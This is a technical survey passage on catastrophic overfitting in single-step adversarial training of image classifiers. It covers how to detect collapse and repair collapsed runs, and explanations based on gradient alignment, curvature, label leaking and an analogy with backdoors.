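A weak test attack is worse than none, because it can make a collapsed run look unusually successful. After the collapse, robust accuracy measured with a three-step PGD attack (step size 2/255) rose to 86%, while PGD-10 defeated the network.

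A useful log would include:

- **PGD-10 accuracy on a fixed set of held-out images**, at least once per epoch. With 1,000 images and a true accuracy of 45%, the standard error is about 1.6 points. With a single batch of 128 it is 4.4 points, which is enough to notice a fall to zero but not a fall of eight points.
- **Accuracy on perturbed training images**, which costs nothing extra. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) links collapse to the moment when the training attack stops fooling the network. Zhao and colleagues found that collapsed networks were at least as accurate on attacked training images as on clean ones. One of their collapsed CIFAR-100 networks scored 39.4% on clean test images and 47.4% under FGSM, so the "attack" was helping it.
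- **The distance between the network's outputs on FGSM and PGD examples.** Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer*, tracked this over 200 epochs. It jumped at collapse, around epoch 30 for plain FGSM and epoch 180 with a random start. In PGD-7 training it stayed stable.
- **Clean accuracy**, because an abrupt rise is a reason to run a stronger attack.

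Monitoring a run can change whether it collapses. Pan found that adding measurements during an epoch altered the sequence of random numbers and therefore which seeds collapsed. Giving the monitoring code its own random-number generator should avoid this.

### Stopping early

The simplest rescue is to stop and go back. Wong and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Save the weights at the end of each epoch.
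2. Attack one minibatch of training images with five-step PGD.
3. If accuracy on that minibatch has suddenly dropped, stop training and return to the last weights saved before the drop.

Training images are good enough for this check because a collapsed network fails on them too. But given Pan's result with three steps, ten steps would be safer than five.

Wong and colleagues applied early stopping to two of their failed CIFAR-10 recipes. Plain FGSM then kept 38.86% robust accuracy instead of none, and random-start FGSM with the oversized 16/255 step kept 40.38%. Their working recipe had six to seven points more robust accuracy than either, and 13 points more clean accuracy than their roughly 71%. Judging by the training times, the runs stopped about two-thirds to three-quarters of the way through, before the learning rate had fully decayed.

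*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* also criticizes early stopping for leaving the network undertrained. How much this matters depends on when the collapse comes. Li and colleagues ran random-start FGSM with 25 seeds on a 100-epoch schedule that cut the learning rate at epochs 50 and 75. Every run collapsed before epoch 70. Runs that collapsed before the first cut performed poorly even at their best, while those that collapsed later had already outperformed the standard 30-epoch recipe.

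### Repairing the network and carrying on

A collapsed network can regain its robustness surprisingly fast, which makes it possible to continue the run. Li and colleagues switch briefly to a stronger attack:

1. Train with random-start FGSM.
2. Every 20 batches, measure PGD accuracy on a randomly chosen validation batch.
3. If it is more than 10 points below the previous measurement, train with ten-step PGD for the next 20 batches.
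4. Measure again, and go back to FGSM unless accuracy has dropped again.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this gave 48.43% robust accuracy in 28 minutes, compared with 46.14% in 12 minutes for the 30-epoch FGSM recipe and 51.74% in 166 minutes for full PGD training. Switching permanently to PGD after epoch 70 raised robust accuracy to 53.09%, in 41 minutes. Part of the improvement over the 30-epoch recipe comes from longer training, which the repairs make possible.

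Li and colleagues also checked that the repaired network could resist attacks other than PGD. Immediately after a recovery, it had 40.22% accuracy under PGD-10 and 38.68% under FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack. The procedure even worked for plain FGSM, although the network then collapsed and recovered more often.

The detection rule is rather crude. If each validation batch has 128 images, chance alone will produce a drop of more than 10 points in roughly one check in twenty. These false alarms do little harm, since they only add PGD training. A more serious weakness is that the rule compares each measurement only with the one just before it. If 20 batches of PGD fail to restore the network, accuracy is low at both checks, so there is no new drop to trigger the rule, and FGSM training resumes on a collapsed network.

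Zhao and colleagues repaired collapsed networks with one epoch of training on clean images, which normally does nothing for robustness, followed by more single-step training. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, random-start FGSM ended with 0.00% accuracy under PGD-50. When the repair updated all the weights, final accuracy was 21.75%, and all three runs stayed stable to the end. Updating only the first layers failed in all three runs. They warn that collapse tends to return after the repair, so the run needs continued monitoring.

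### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan's remedy uses the moving average as a backup copy of the robust network:

1. Update the average w̄ after every batch.
2. At the end of each epoch, measure the PGD-10 accuracy of the raw weights on 1,000 validation images.
3. Subtract the result from the best value so far in the run.
4. If the difference is more than 8 points, replace the raw weights with w̄ and continue training.
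5. After a reset, wait at least three epochs before another, and allow no more than five resets in a run.

The benchmark's protocol already includes the average and the validation test, so the rule adds no passes through the network. The waiting period prevents an immediate second reset, since the restored network usually starts somewhat below its previous best.

Pan did not apply the rule to plain FGSM in the main experiments, but to a stronger single-step method designed for it. Each pixel starts at +ε/2 or −ε/2, moves by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, and is then subject to the usual clipping. The loss is

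$$L = \mathrm{CE}(z_c, y) + \frac{\gamma}{B}\,\|Z_c - Z_a\|_* + m\,\|z_c - z_a\|_2^2 .$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on the clean image. The vectors z_c and z_a are the network's outputs for the clean and perturbed versions of an image, and Z_c and Z_a stack those outputs for a batch of B images. The last term penalizes the difference between the two outputs for each image. The middle term penalizes the same differences across the batch, using the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values). The weights γ and m increase during training. The method needs three forward passes per update. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7–0.8 hours for the strongest of the faster methods and about 2 hours for PGD training.

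Without resets, this method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. The collapsed runs scored 7.57% and 7.48% under AutoAttack, while the other two averaged 50.67%. With the reset rule, four runs scored 50.19%, 50.40%, 50.61% and 50.60%. Their average of 50.45% is almost the same as the 50.49% scored by the benchmark's best multi-step method.

These four runs are weaker evidence for resetting than they appear, because the rule never triggered in three of them. One of those three used a seed that had collapsed without the rule, so something other than a reset, most likely a small change in the random numbers, kept it robust. Only one run needed rescuing. Pan's text lists three resets for that run, but the results table lists four. The rule never triggered in the main CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet runs either, so the good results there are due to the training method.

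### The threshold and the controls

Pan chose the 8-point threshold because healthy runs, over 600 epochs in total, never fell more than 6.5 points below their best, whereas the first bad epoch of every observed collapse was at least 9.6 points below. The best evidence that resetting works comes from the seed that did need it, where two runs with different thresholds were identical up to epoch 18. With a threshold of 8 points, the program reset the weights after the first bad epoch, and the network finished at 50.61% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, it reset them one epoch later, when the average already included too many collapsed weights, and the network finished at 7.94%.

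Setting the threshold too low does much less damage. With a threshold of 3 points, the program made two to five unnecessary resets per run, and the three networks still scored between 49.90% and 50.54%. On a new dataset, it therefore makes sense to start with a low threshold and check how much validation accuracy fluctuates in healthy runs before raising it.

Pan also varied what happened at the moment of rescue:

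| Intervention | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reset when validation accuracy drops 8 points | 50.61% |
| Reset at epoch 18, with no detection | 49.99% |
| Change the loss on detection, without a reset | 7.05% |
| Pull the weights gently towards the average throughout | 50.11–50.45% in four runs, 7.14% in a fifth |
| Pull 2.5 times as hard | 8.15% |

The fixed reset at epoch 18 worked because Pan already knew when that seed would collapse. Its success shows that restoring the averaged weights is enough if the timing is right. The gentle pull failed in one run because its strength depended on differences between the network's output distributions, which stayed small while robustness slowly declined. The reset rule, which measures robustness directly, rescued the same seed.

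Restoring only part of the network doesn't work. In one of the collapsed FGSM runs, Pan returned the layers that had changed most to their healthy values, but the damage was spread too widely for replacing a few layers to undo it. PGD-10 accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse.

### Where the reset fails

Four runs without a collapse don't show that collapse is rare. If the true collapse rate is p, the chance of seeing none in four runs is (1 − p)⁴. That chance stays above 5% until p reaches 53%, so the result is compatible with a method that collapses half the time.

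The rule does not rescue plain FGSM training, where it gave 38.34% under AutoAttack, about the same as the benchmark's 37.28% from keeping the best averaged checkpoint. Without a cap on resets, the program made 68 of them in 100 epochs. Pan attributes the failure to the weights in plain FGSM training drifting persistently in one direction, which eventually shifts the average too. A reset also leaves the training attack unchanged, so the restored network trains under the same conditions in which it collapsed. This may be why Li and colleagues could keep plain FGSM going with short periods of PGD training, which do change the attack.

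Some failures never trigger the rule. One collapsed run of Pan's base method still had 59.2% PGD-10 accuracy on validation images at the end of training, and its cosine was a healthy 0.85. On test images, it kept only 25.6% under PGD-50 and 7.57% under AutoAttack. Pan concludes that the network had memorized the validation distribution, but the validation attack used ten steps and the PGD test attack used 50, so some of the gap may come from the weaker attack. Clean accuracy was a better clue, at 92.6% on test images compared with about 80% in healthy runs of the same method.

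## Why a single step stops finding the worst case

FGSM relies on the loss rising all the way from the clean image to the edge of the budget.

### A worked example

Let t be the fraction of the budget used along the attack direction, so that t = 0 is the clean image and t = 1 is the FGSM point. Suppose the loss along this line is

$$L(t) = 0.5 + 6t(1-t).$$

The slope of the loss at t is 6 − 12t. At the clean image, where t = 0, the slope is 6, and a straight line with that slope would reach a loss of 6.5 at t = 1. FGSM therefore jumps to t = 1, but the loss there is only 0.5, the same as on the clean image. An attack that moves in steps of 0.25 and recomputes the slope each time stops halfway, at the true maximum of 2.0.

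| t | Loss | Slope | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean image) | 0.5 | 6 | 61% |
| 0.25 | 1.625 | 3 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 14% |
| 1 (FGSM point) | 0.5 | −6 | 61% |

The last column assumes the usual classification loss, for which the probability of the correct label is e^(−L). The network classifies the image correctly at both ends of the line and probably gets it wrong in the middle.

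Training on the FGSM point does not fix this. If we replace the 6 in the formula with an adjustable height c, the loss at the FGSM point, t = 1, is 0.5 for every c. Its derivative with respect to c is therefore zero, and gradient descent does not change the peak. At the multi-step point, t = 0.5, the derivative is 0.25, so training there lowers the peak. The constant loss at t = 1 is a one-dimensional version of the flat training loss that Pan measured as the weights drifted.

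*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that single-step attacks also stop maximizing the loss in the later stages of real training runs.

### Gradient alignment

A real image has thousands of inputs, so checking one line isn't enough. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how linear the loss is around an image by comparing its gradient at two points:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big].$$

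Gradient alignment is the average cosine between the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at the same image with random noise η added, where each entry of η is uniform between −ε and ε. It is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and near 0 if their directions are unrelated. Computing it takes two gradients per image and no multi-step attack.

During a plain FGSM training run on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, gradient alignment on test images fell from 0.95 to 0.05 around epoch 23. Within the same epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell along with gradient alignment.

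Alignment was already 0.85 when training began. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove a similar result for a simple network with one convolutional layer and random initial weights. As the numbers of filters and image patches grow, its alignment cannot be below 0.5, and it is close to 1 for small budgets. Single-step training therefore starts with a network on which its attack works, and the attack fails only after the weights have changed considerably.

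Random noise rarely lands near the corner of the box that FGSM moves to. Teymourian and colleagues instead compare the gradient at the start of the attack with the gradient at the point it reaches. As in free training, the second gradient costs almost nothing. For a small step α along a direction v, they show that

$$1 - \cos \;\approx\; \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\|h_\perp\|^2, \qquad h = \frac{Hv}{\|g\|},$$

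where g is the gradient, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and h⊥ is the part of h perpendicular to g. On the same surface, doubling a small step roughly quadruples the misalignment.

### A collapse with four filters

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced a collapse in a network small enough to inspect. It had one convolutional layer with four 3 × 3 filters, followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and a fully connected layer. The network collapsed around epoch 6 of FGSM training at 10/255.

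One of the four filters had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel-level noise. After the collapse, this filter and its outgoing weights kept growing, unlike the other three. Setting the filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse.

One filter could do this because of the ReLU. On a clean image, the filter's outputs were mostly negative, and the ReLU set those to zero. A little random noise pushed nearly half of them above zero. Only patches with positive outputs contribute to the gradient, so the noise greatly changed which patches contributed.

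For a network with a single filter and equally weighted patches, the alignment is the number of patches active on both the clean and the noisy image, divided by the geometric mean of the numbers active on each. If 4 of 100 patches are active on the clean image and 50 on the noisy one, at most 4 can be active on both, so the alignment is at most 4/√(4 × 50), or about 0.28.

Collapse doesn't require a deep network or a huge number of weights. But in deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify particular filters responsible for it. This is consistent with Pan's finding that restoring a few layers did not repair a collapsed network.

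### Robust at both ends, vulnerable in between

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, found the pattern of the worked example in real networks. After a collapse, the network could classify an image correctly at the clean point and at the FGSM point, but wrongly somewhere between them. They call this decision boundary distortion and measure it in three steps:

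1. Select the images that the network classifies correctly both clean and under FGSM.
2. For each one, test 100 points along the line to the FGSM point.
3. Compute the share of these images that the network misclassifies at one or more of the points.

In one experiment, a network was trained for 200 epochs with random-start FGSM at 8/255. Distortion first appeared at epoch 22, just as accuracy under PGD-7 fell sharply. It disappeared around epoch 45, and robustness returned. Shortly after epoch 70 the distortion came back, and the network never recovered. Two-step PGD training and TRADES, another multi-step method, showed no distortion. Because distortion and vulnerability appeared and disappeared together, this run is better evidence of a link between them than a single collapse would be.

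Teymourian and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied the FGSM step size on a collapsed network trained at 8/255. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 and was high again at 6/255. When they stepped in the opposite direction, accuracy was high at 2/255 and dropped sharply at 6/255. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) also found a vulnerable interval in an FGSM-trained network.

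If the weak points lie inside the budget, a multi-step attack should end up with smaller perturbations after a collapse. Kim and colleagues found this for PGD-7. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) found it for an attack in which each step moves part of the way towards a corner of the box of allowed perturbations. When successive gradients point to different corners, the steps partly cancel and the perturbation stays small. On 1,000 validation images, perturbations were large when the network was most robust, at epoch 15, and began to shrink around epoch 23 as it collapsed. The change was visible even with a two-step version of the attack that fooled the network on only 16% of images.

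A single-step attack can also fail without a vulnerable interval, if its steps become too short. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* also reports training runs that used one step of DeepFool, an attack that uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the decision boundary and moves about that far. These runs collapsed too, because the steps had become too short, but no new boundary appeared along the attack direction, and larger perturbations remained more damaging than smaller ones.

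### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues' explanation is that the network needs training perturbations from the whole allowed region. The worked example makes this look plausible, since training on points near t = 0.5 would lower the peak.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the idea by changing PGD-10 training to move every finished perturbation to a corner of the box. Robust accuracy averaged 50.64% over five seeds, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training. A network can therefore become robust by training only on corners, as long as the attack finds harmful ones.

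Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the perturbation. After the random start, a step of α and clipping, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

$$\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}.$$

With the recommended step of 1.25ε, the formula gives a perturbation length of about 0.89ε, or 7.1/255 when ε is 8/255. The error of the linear approximation grows with the square of this length, so it is about a fifth smaller than for plain FGSM. With a step of 2ε, the formula gives exactly ε, so the random start no longer shortens the perturbation. Wong and colleagues' training run with that step collapsed.

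If length is what matters, plain FGSM with a slightly shorter step should do as well as FGSM with a random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried a step of 7/255 without noise, keeping ε at 8/255 and using early stopping for every method. Robust accuracy was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for random-start FGSM and 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full step. The randomness seems to add very little at this budget.

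But other experiments show that perturbations don't have to be short to prevent collapse. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* kept the random start but did not clip perturbations to the budget, which made them longer. If the noise is independent of the gradient's sign, a step of ε without clipping gives a root-mean-square change of 1.15ε, more than plain FGSM. Removing the clipping raised robust accuracy from 43.57% to 47.56% and the largest workable ε from 8/255 to 11/255. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues, 2022) raises the same objection. It cites *Make Some Noise* (2022), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, which prevented collapse with larger perturbations.

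Reducing the average perturbation size does not always prevent collapse either. Kim and colleagues had a method that chose a separate perturbation size for each image and did not collapse. They recorded its average size in each epoch and used that as the budget for random-start FGSM for every image. The FGSM run collapsed even though its perturbations had the same average size. A single size for all images can still overshoot the peak on some of them.

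### Steep gradients, long steps and large budgets

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, studied which images are most likely to cause a collapse. They first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random-start FGSM at 8/255 and a step of 10/255, and the model stayed robust. They recorded the length of each image's gradient at its random starting point, averaged it over the 30 epochs, and sorted the images by that average.

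They then trained a new network with a step of 14/255 to provoke a collapse. The loss surface became distorted first for the tenth of images with the largest gradients, and its highest point was in the middle of the perturbation budget. The surface was much less distorted for the tenth with the smallest gradients.

In a further experiment, separate networks were trained on the 20%, 30% or 40% of images with the smallest gradients and on the same shares with the largest. All networks trained for the same number of iterations, and each subset had nearly balanced classes. With a perturbation limit of 8/255 and a step size of 10/255, none collapsed. As the step size increased, the networks trained on large-gradient images collapsed first.

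The sorting came from a run without a collapse, so a collapse could not have caused the large gradients. That makes this better evidence about causes than the roughly 35-fold rise in the squared gradient norm that Kim and colleagues measured during a collapse. However, the gradient of the usual classification loss shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the correct label, so images with large gradients are often also hard to classify. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of large gradients from the effect of difficulty.

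Huang, Fan and colleagues found that, until a collapse occurs, longer steps bring the single-step attack closer to PGD-10 and make the trained network more robust. Using a small step for every image is therefore not a good solution, so some methods adapt the step to each image.

The worked example also shows why a larger budget is riskier. If its full budget is 8/255, the loss peaks at 4/255. FGSM would find the true maximum for any budget up to 4/255, because the loss rises until that point. At 6/255 it would reach a loss of 1.625 instead of the maximum of 2.0, and at 8/255 it would not raise the loss at all.

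Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results on CIFAR-10 follow this pattern. The table gives robust accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, averaged over five seeds without early stopping. Each network was tested at the perturbation budget it was trained with.

| Training attack | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| Random-start FGSM | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| Free training, m = 8 | 45.90% | 0.00% |
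| PGD-2 | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD-10 | 50.04% | 33.24% |

At 16/255, the standard deviation for PGD-2 was 14 points, which suggests that only some seeds collapsed. Two steps of 8/255 can also overshoot.

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* reports that using a larger budget in training than in testing gives multi-step methods some extra robustness, but doesn't help single-step methods (plain and random-start FGSM) because they collapse.

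### Is lost linearity a cause or a symptom?

The immediate reason the attack fails is that the loss is no longer linear, since FGSM always finds the worst case when the gradient is constant. It is harder to explain why training produces weights that make the loss so curved.

Timing offers some evidence that the loss becomes curved before the network becomes vulnerable. In an FGSM run that Teymourian and colleagues examined batch by batch, gradient alignment and their own measure both began to drop at about batch 3,775, while accuracy under FGSM and PGD did not visibly diverge until about batch 3,825. The cosine that Pan tracked gave a longer warning. But accuracy falls only when predicted labels change, so it would lag behind alignment even if the curvature and the vulnerability appeared at the same time.

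Falling alignment doesn't always lead to collapse. In FGSM training on ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw alignment decline gradually over the epochs while the network stayed robust.

Deliberately changing the linearity is a stronger test than observing it. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss, FGSM training no longer collapsed, even at 16/255. This suggests that collapse depends on losing linearity, but it doesn't explain why linearity is lost without the penalty.

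Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for an earlier cause in the data. They added a faint pattern, different for each class, to each CIFAR-10 image and trained at 6/255. They measured curvature as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, averaged over 100 training images. Before epoch 8, curvature rose steeply under both FGSM and PGD training. It then levelled off under PGD, but under FGSM it shot up as the network collapsed and ended 100 times higher. They saw the same two phases on unaltered CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

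Curvature therefore rises early in multi-step training too. But PGD recomputes the gradient as it moves, so it can still find the loss peaks, and training on them limits the curvature. Once curvature makes FGSM overshoot the peaks, the training loss no longer penalizes them, so they can keep growing and the attack's failure increasingly adds to the curvature that caused it.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues then removed from the original images whatever overlapped with the added patterns. Curvature stayed low under both kinds of training, and training did not collapse at any combination of pattern strength and budget they tried. They conclude that curvature grows because the network has to combine the patterns with features of the original images. The change also made the task much easier, because a linear classifier could now separate the classes robustly using the patterns alone. The experiment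 shows that the data can determine whether a collapse occurs, but the easier task could explain both the low curvature and the lack of collapse.

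## What the network learns when it collapses

A network that resists every perturbation within the budget also resists FGSM, so training could keep the loss low without the network collapsing. Several groups have tried to explain why networks often collapse anyway by studying which image features they use and whether they also learn to use the perturbations.

### Provoking a collapse with a pattern

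The class patterns that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added to CIFAR-10 made FGSM training collapse at budgets where it is normally stable. An altered image is

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y).$$

Here v(y) is the pattern for class y, made of +1s and −1s, and β is how much it changes each pixel. The patterns are broad light and dark areas, which overlap strongly with the content of natural photographs. Test images carry the same patterns, so a network could classify them from the pattern alone.

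At budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, the outcome depended on how β compared with ε:

- **β far below ε:** the network ignored the patterns, and its robust accuracy was about the same as on the original images.
- **β far above ε:** the network used the patterns, which were strong enough to survive the attack, and its robust accuracy was high.
- **β close to ε:** training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero.

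At 2/255 there was no collapse, while at 8/255, where the original images already cause one, training collapsed at most pattern strengths.

In the middle range, the pattern is strong enough to classify clean images but too weak to withstand an attack. Suppose two classes have patterns +u and −u, where u has length 1, and a classifier uses only the sign of u · x̃. For an image of the first class, this score is β + u · x. If u · x, the photograph's own overlap with u, can be anything from −γ to γ, the lowest possible score is β − γ. An attacker who moves the image a distance ε against u lowers the score by another ε. The pattern alone therefore gives perfect clean accuracy once β exceeds γ, but gives robustness only once β exceeds γ + ε. With γ = 2 and ε = 6, the middle range is β between 2 and 8.

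Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained networks with ε = 6/255 and β = 8/255, then tested them on images with the right patterns, with no patterns, and with the patterns swapped between classes to see which information the networks used. The network from ordinary training relied entirely on the patterns. It was almost perfect with the right ones and almost always wrong with swapped ones. The PGD-trained network used both the patterns and the photographs. The FGSM-trained network behaved like the PGD-trained one until it collapsed at around epoch 8, and then like the one from ordinary training.

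The network also lost some of what it had learned about the photographs. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer. The classifier's accuracy on the original images rose throughout the network's PGD training, but with FGSM training it began to fall after the collapse.

They also induced collapse on CIFAR-100, SVHN and two ImageNet subsets, with a larger network, and with random patterns. On ImageNet-100, one of the subsets, even 50-step PGD failed to find adversarial examples after the collapse, and only AutoAttack revealed that the network wasn't robust.

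### Why combining features might bend the loss

A preference for easy features doesn't by itself explain why FGSM stops working. The explanation also depends on the earlier conjecture that curvature grows because the network has to combine easy features with robust ones.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues prove that some classification problems require such a combination. In their construction, one input value separates the two classes perfectly, but many examples lie so close to the threshold that a small perturbation carries them across it. The other inputs are zeros and ones, which small perturbations can't flip. Checking whether a certain group of them contains an odd or even number of ones gives the correct label for examples near the threshold and the wrong label for those far from it. A robust classifier therefore has to use the odd-even rule near the threshold and the single value elsewhere,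 which no linear classifier can do.

The theorem gives the conjecture only limited support. It shows that the decision rule has to be non-linear overall, but not that the loss has to curve sharply within the perturbation budget around each image. PGD-trained networks also combined both kinds of features, yet their curvature levelled off.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested real images without added patterns. When they filtered the fine detail out of CIFAR-10, FGSM training at 8/255 reached 47.0% robust accuracy instead of 0.0%, close to the 49.7% that PGD training reached on the same filtered images. At 16/255, robust accuracy stayed at zero even with filtering. Fine detail therefore contributes to collapse at the usual budget of 8/255, but it can't be the only cause.

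### Reading the label from the attack

FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation may contain information about that label. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found signs that a network can learn to use this information. They trained an Inception v3 network on a mixture of clean and FGSM images from ImageNet. At ε = 8/255, it classified 88.7% of FGSM images correctly but only 76.6% of clean ones.

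They called this label leaking. They defined an image's label as leaked if the network classifies the attacked image correctly when the attack used the true label, but incorrectly when it didn't. They suggested that FGSM alters images in such a simple, predictable way that the network learns to recognize the alteration. The effect vanished when they used an iterative attack, or a single-step attack that moves the image towards the class the network considers least likely.

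Training with the least-likely-class attack prevented label leaking but did not make the network robust. The network's accuracy under the iterative version of that attack was 3.0% at ε = 8/255, compared with 1.8% for an undefended network.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones, even when the attack did not use true labels. Its simpler explanation is that the FGSM direction sometimes lowers the loss instead of raising it. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports both label leaking and gradient masking in models trained with one large step, so the two are hard to tell apart by accuracy alone.

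He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, devised a more direct test. They gave each image a random label and computed the FGSM perturbation for that label:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{\text{random}})\big).$$

They then counted how often the network predicted the random label. The perturbation is supposed to make that label less likely. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation with no effect should give a rate of about 10%, the level expected by chance, and a working attack should give less. In collapsed ResNet-18 networks, the rate reached about 40% at 8/255 and over 90% at 16/255. He et al. call this self-fitting, because the network has learned to recognize information that came from its own gradients.

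The attack's effect also depends on its step size. In one example from the network trained at 16/255, small steps made the chosen label less likely, as an attack should, while steps close to the full budget made it more likely. This agrees with the earlier finding that collapsed networks are vulnerable partway along the attack direction but accurate at the full step.

Pan describes the training attack as having no effect after a collapse, which seems to conflict with self-fitting, but the difference may be one of timing. Pan examined the batches around the collapse, whereas He and colleagues found that the random-label rate rose gradually as training continued after it. The perturbation may first stop causing errors, and the network may only later learn to use it to classify images. He and colleagues also switched off weight decay, which normally keeps weights small, to make collapse easier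 to reproduce, so their networks may have relied on the perturbations more than usual.

### Looking for the part that reads the label

He and colleagues searched the first layer of a collapsed network for the part that might extract the label from the perturbation. The layer had 64 channels, each the output of one filter, and they removed the channel whose output varied most across the training images. In a collapsed network trained at 8/255, this lowered FGSM accuracy from 99.3% to 13.0% but changed clean accuracy by 0.4 points. Removing the corresponding channel from a healthy network lowered FGSM accuracy by 2.6 points.

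This is strong evidence that the network uses partly different channels to recognize FGSM images and clean images. The removed channel was necessary for the collapsed network's resistance to FGSM, but removing it did not restore robustness, and PGD accuracy stayed close to zero. When He and colleagues continued training the pruned network, it quickly became robust again, but collapsed after some more epochs.

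In *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) also traced the problem to early layers. They trained a PreActResNet-18 with random-start FGSM at 16/255 and added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time. During the collapse, the loss became sensitive to noise in the early layers first and remained most sensitive there. The largest singular values of the filters, which measure how strongly a filter can amplify its input, almost tripled in those layers.

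Lin and colleagues then deleted weights from a collapsed network. Removing the largest 10% of weights in the first five layers reduced FGSM accuracy from about 26% to about 4% and raised PGD accuracy to 2.65%. Removing small weights had hardly any effect, and removing large weights had less effect in late layers than in early ones.

They interpret the large weights as "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which resist FGSM without providing real robustness. The drop in FGSM accuracy supports the first half of this claim. The recovery under PGD is too small to draw much of a conclusion from, since a network that gave every image the same label would score 10%.

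These results are consistent with the collapse that a Laplace filter caused in a network with only four filters. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues likewise found that FGSM perturbations shifted towards fine detail after a collapse. In each case, the collapsed network was unusually sensitive to small-scale changes in the image.

### Collapse as a weak backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a network by tampering with its training data. The network classifies ordinary images normally, but gives the attacker's chosen label to any image containing a certain mark, called a trigger. A related technique makes images "unlearnable" by adding faint, label-dependent perturbations, so that networks trained on the images learn the perturbations instead of the content.

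Zhao and colleagues argue that catastrophic overfitting is a weak form of what happens with backdoors and unlearnable images, with the FGSM perturbation as the trigger. They note that all three kinds of network do well on images with the added signal and badly under other attacks. Clean accuracy is almost normal in backdoored networks, very low after training on unlearnable images, and in between in collapsed networks. They attribute this difference to the strength of the trigger, since weaker perturbations also do less damage in unlearnable data.

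Zhao and colleagues first tested whether a collapsed network handles perturbations separately from image content. They compared the signs of the FGSM gradients for different classes during training at 16/255. The classes had distinct distributions at epoch 5, before the collapse, but the distributions overlapped completely at epoch 20, after it. They conclude that a separate pathway dominates the gradient after the collapse. But a sharply curved loss could also make gradients look unrelated to class, so the pruning experiment by He and colleagues is better evidence for separate pathways.

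**Universal triggers.** Zhao and colleagues also tested whether all perturbations for a class share a common component. During training, they kept a running average of the perturbation signs for each class and added a loss term that favored perturbations different from that average. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, this raised the final accuracy of random-start FGSM under 50-step PGD from 0.00% to 21.00%. The accuracy of FGSM-MEP, which starts each attack from a running average of earlier perturbations, rose from 3.74% to 30.99%.

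This shows that the extra term prevents collapse, but not that it does so by removing triggers. The term also restrains the network's input gradients, which could prevent collapse by keeping the loss smoother. If the perturbations of different classes overlap completely, any common class signal can only be a small part of them, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge for FGSM-MEP. A more convincing experiment would extract the supposed triggers and use them to cause a collapse, which they leave for future work.

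**Repair by fine-tuning.** If collapse resembles a backdoor, methods for removing backdoors should also work on it. Besides the clean-image repair described earlier, Zhao and colleagues tried giving the first layers new random weights, freezing them, and training the rest of the network for an epoch. This reversed the collapse in all three runs with random-start FGSM, which stayed stable and reached 21.87% accuracy under 50-step PGD, almost the same as after retraining the whole network. With FGSM-MEP, only one run in three stayed stable.

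**Restraining outlier weights.** Collapsed networks also had a few weights that were far larger than the rest of their layer. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty on such weights to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \sum_{w} \exp\!\left(\frac{|w-\bar w|}{\bar w} - 10\right)|w-\bar w|,$$

where w̄ is the average absolute weight in the layer (a tiny constant in the denominator is left out here). The exponential makes the penalty very selective. If a weight differs from w̄ by five times w̄, the factor in front of |w − w̄| is only 0.007, but at twelve times it is 7.4.

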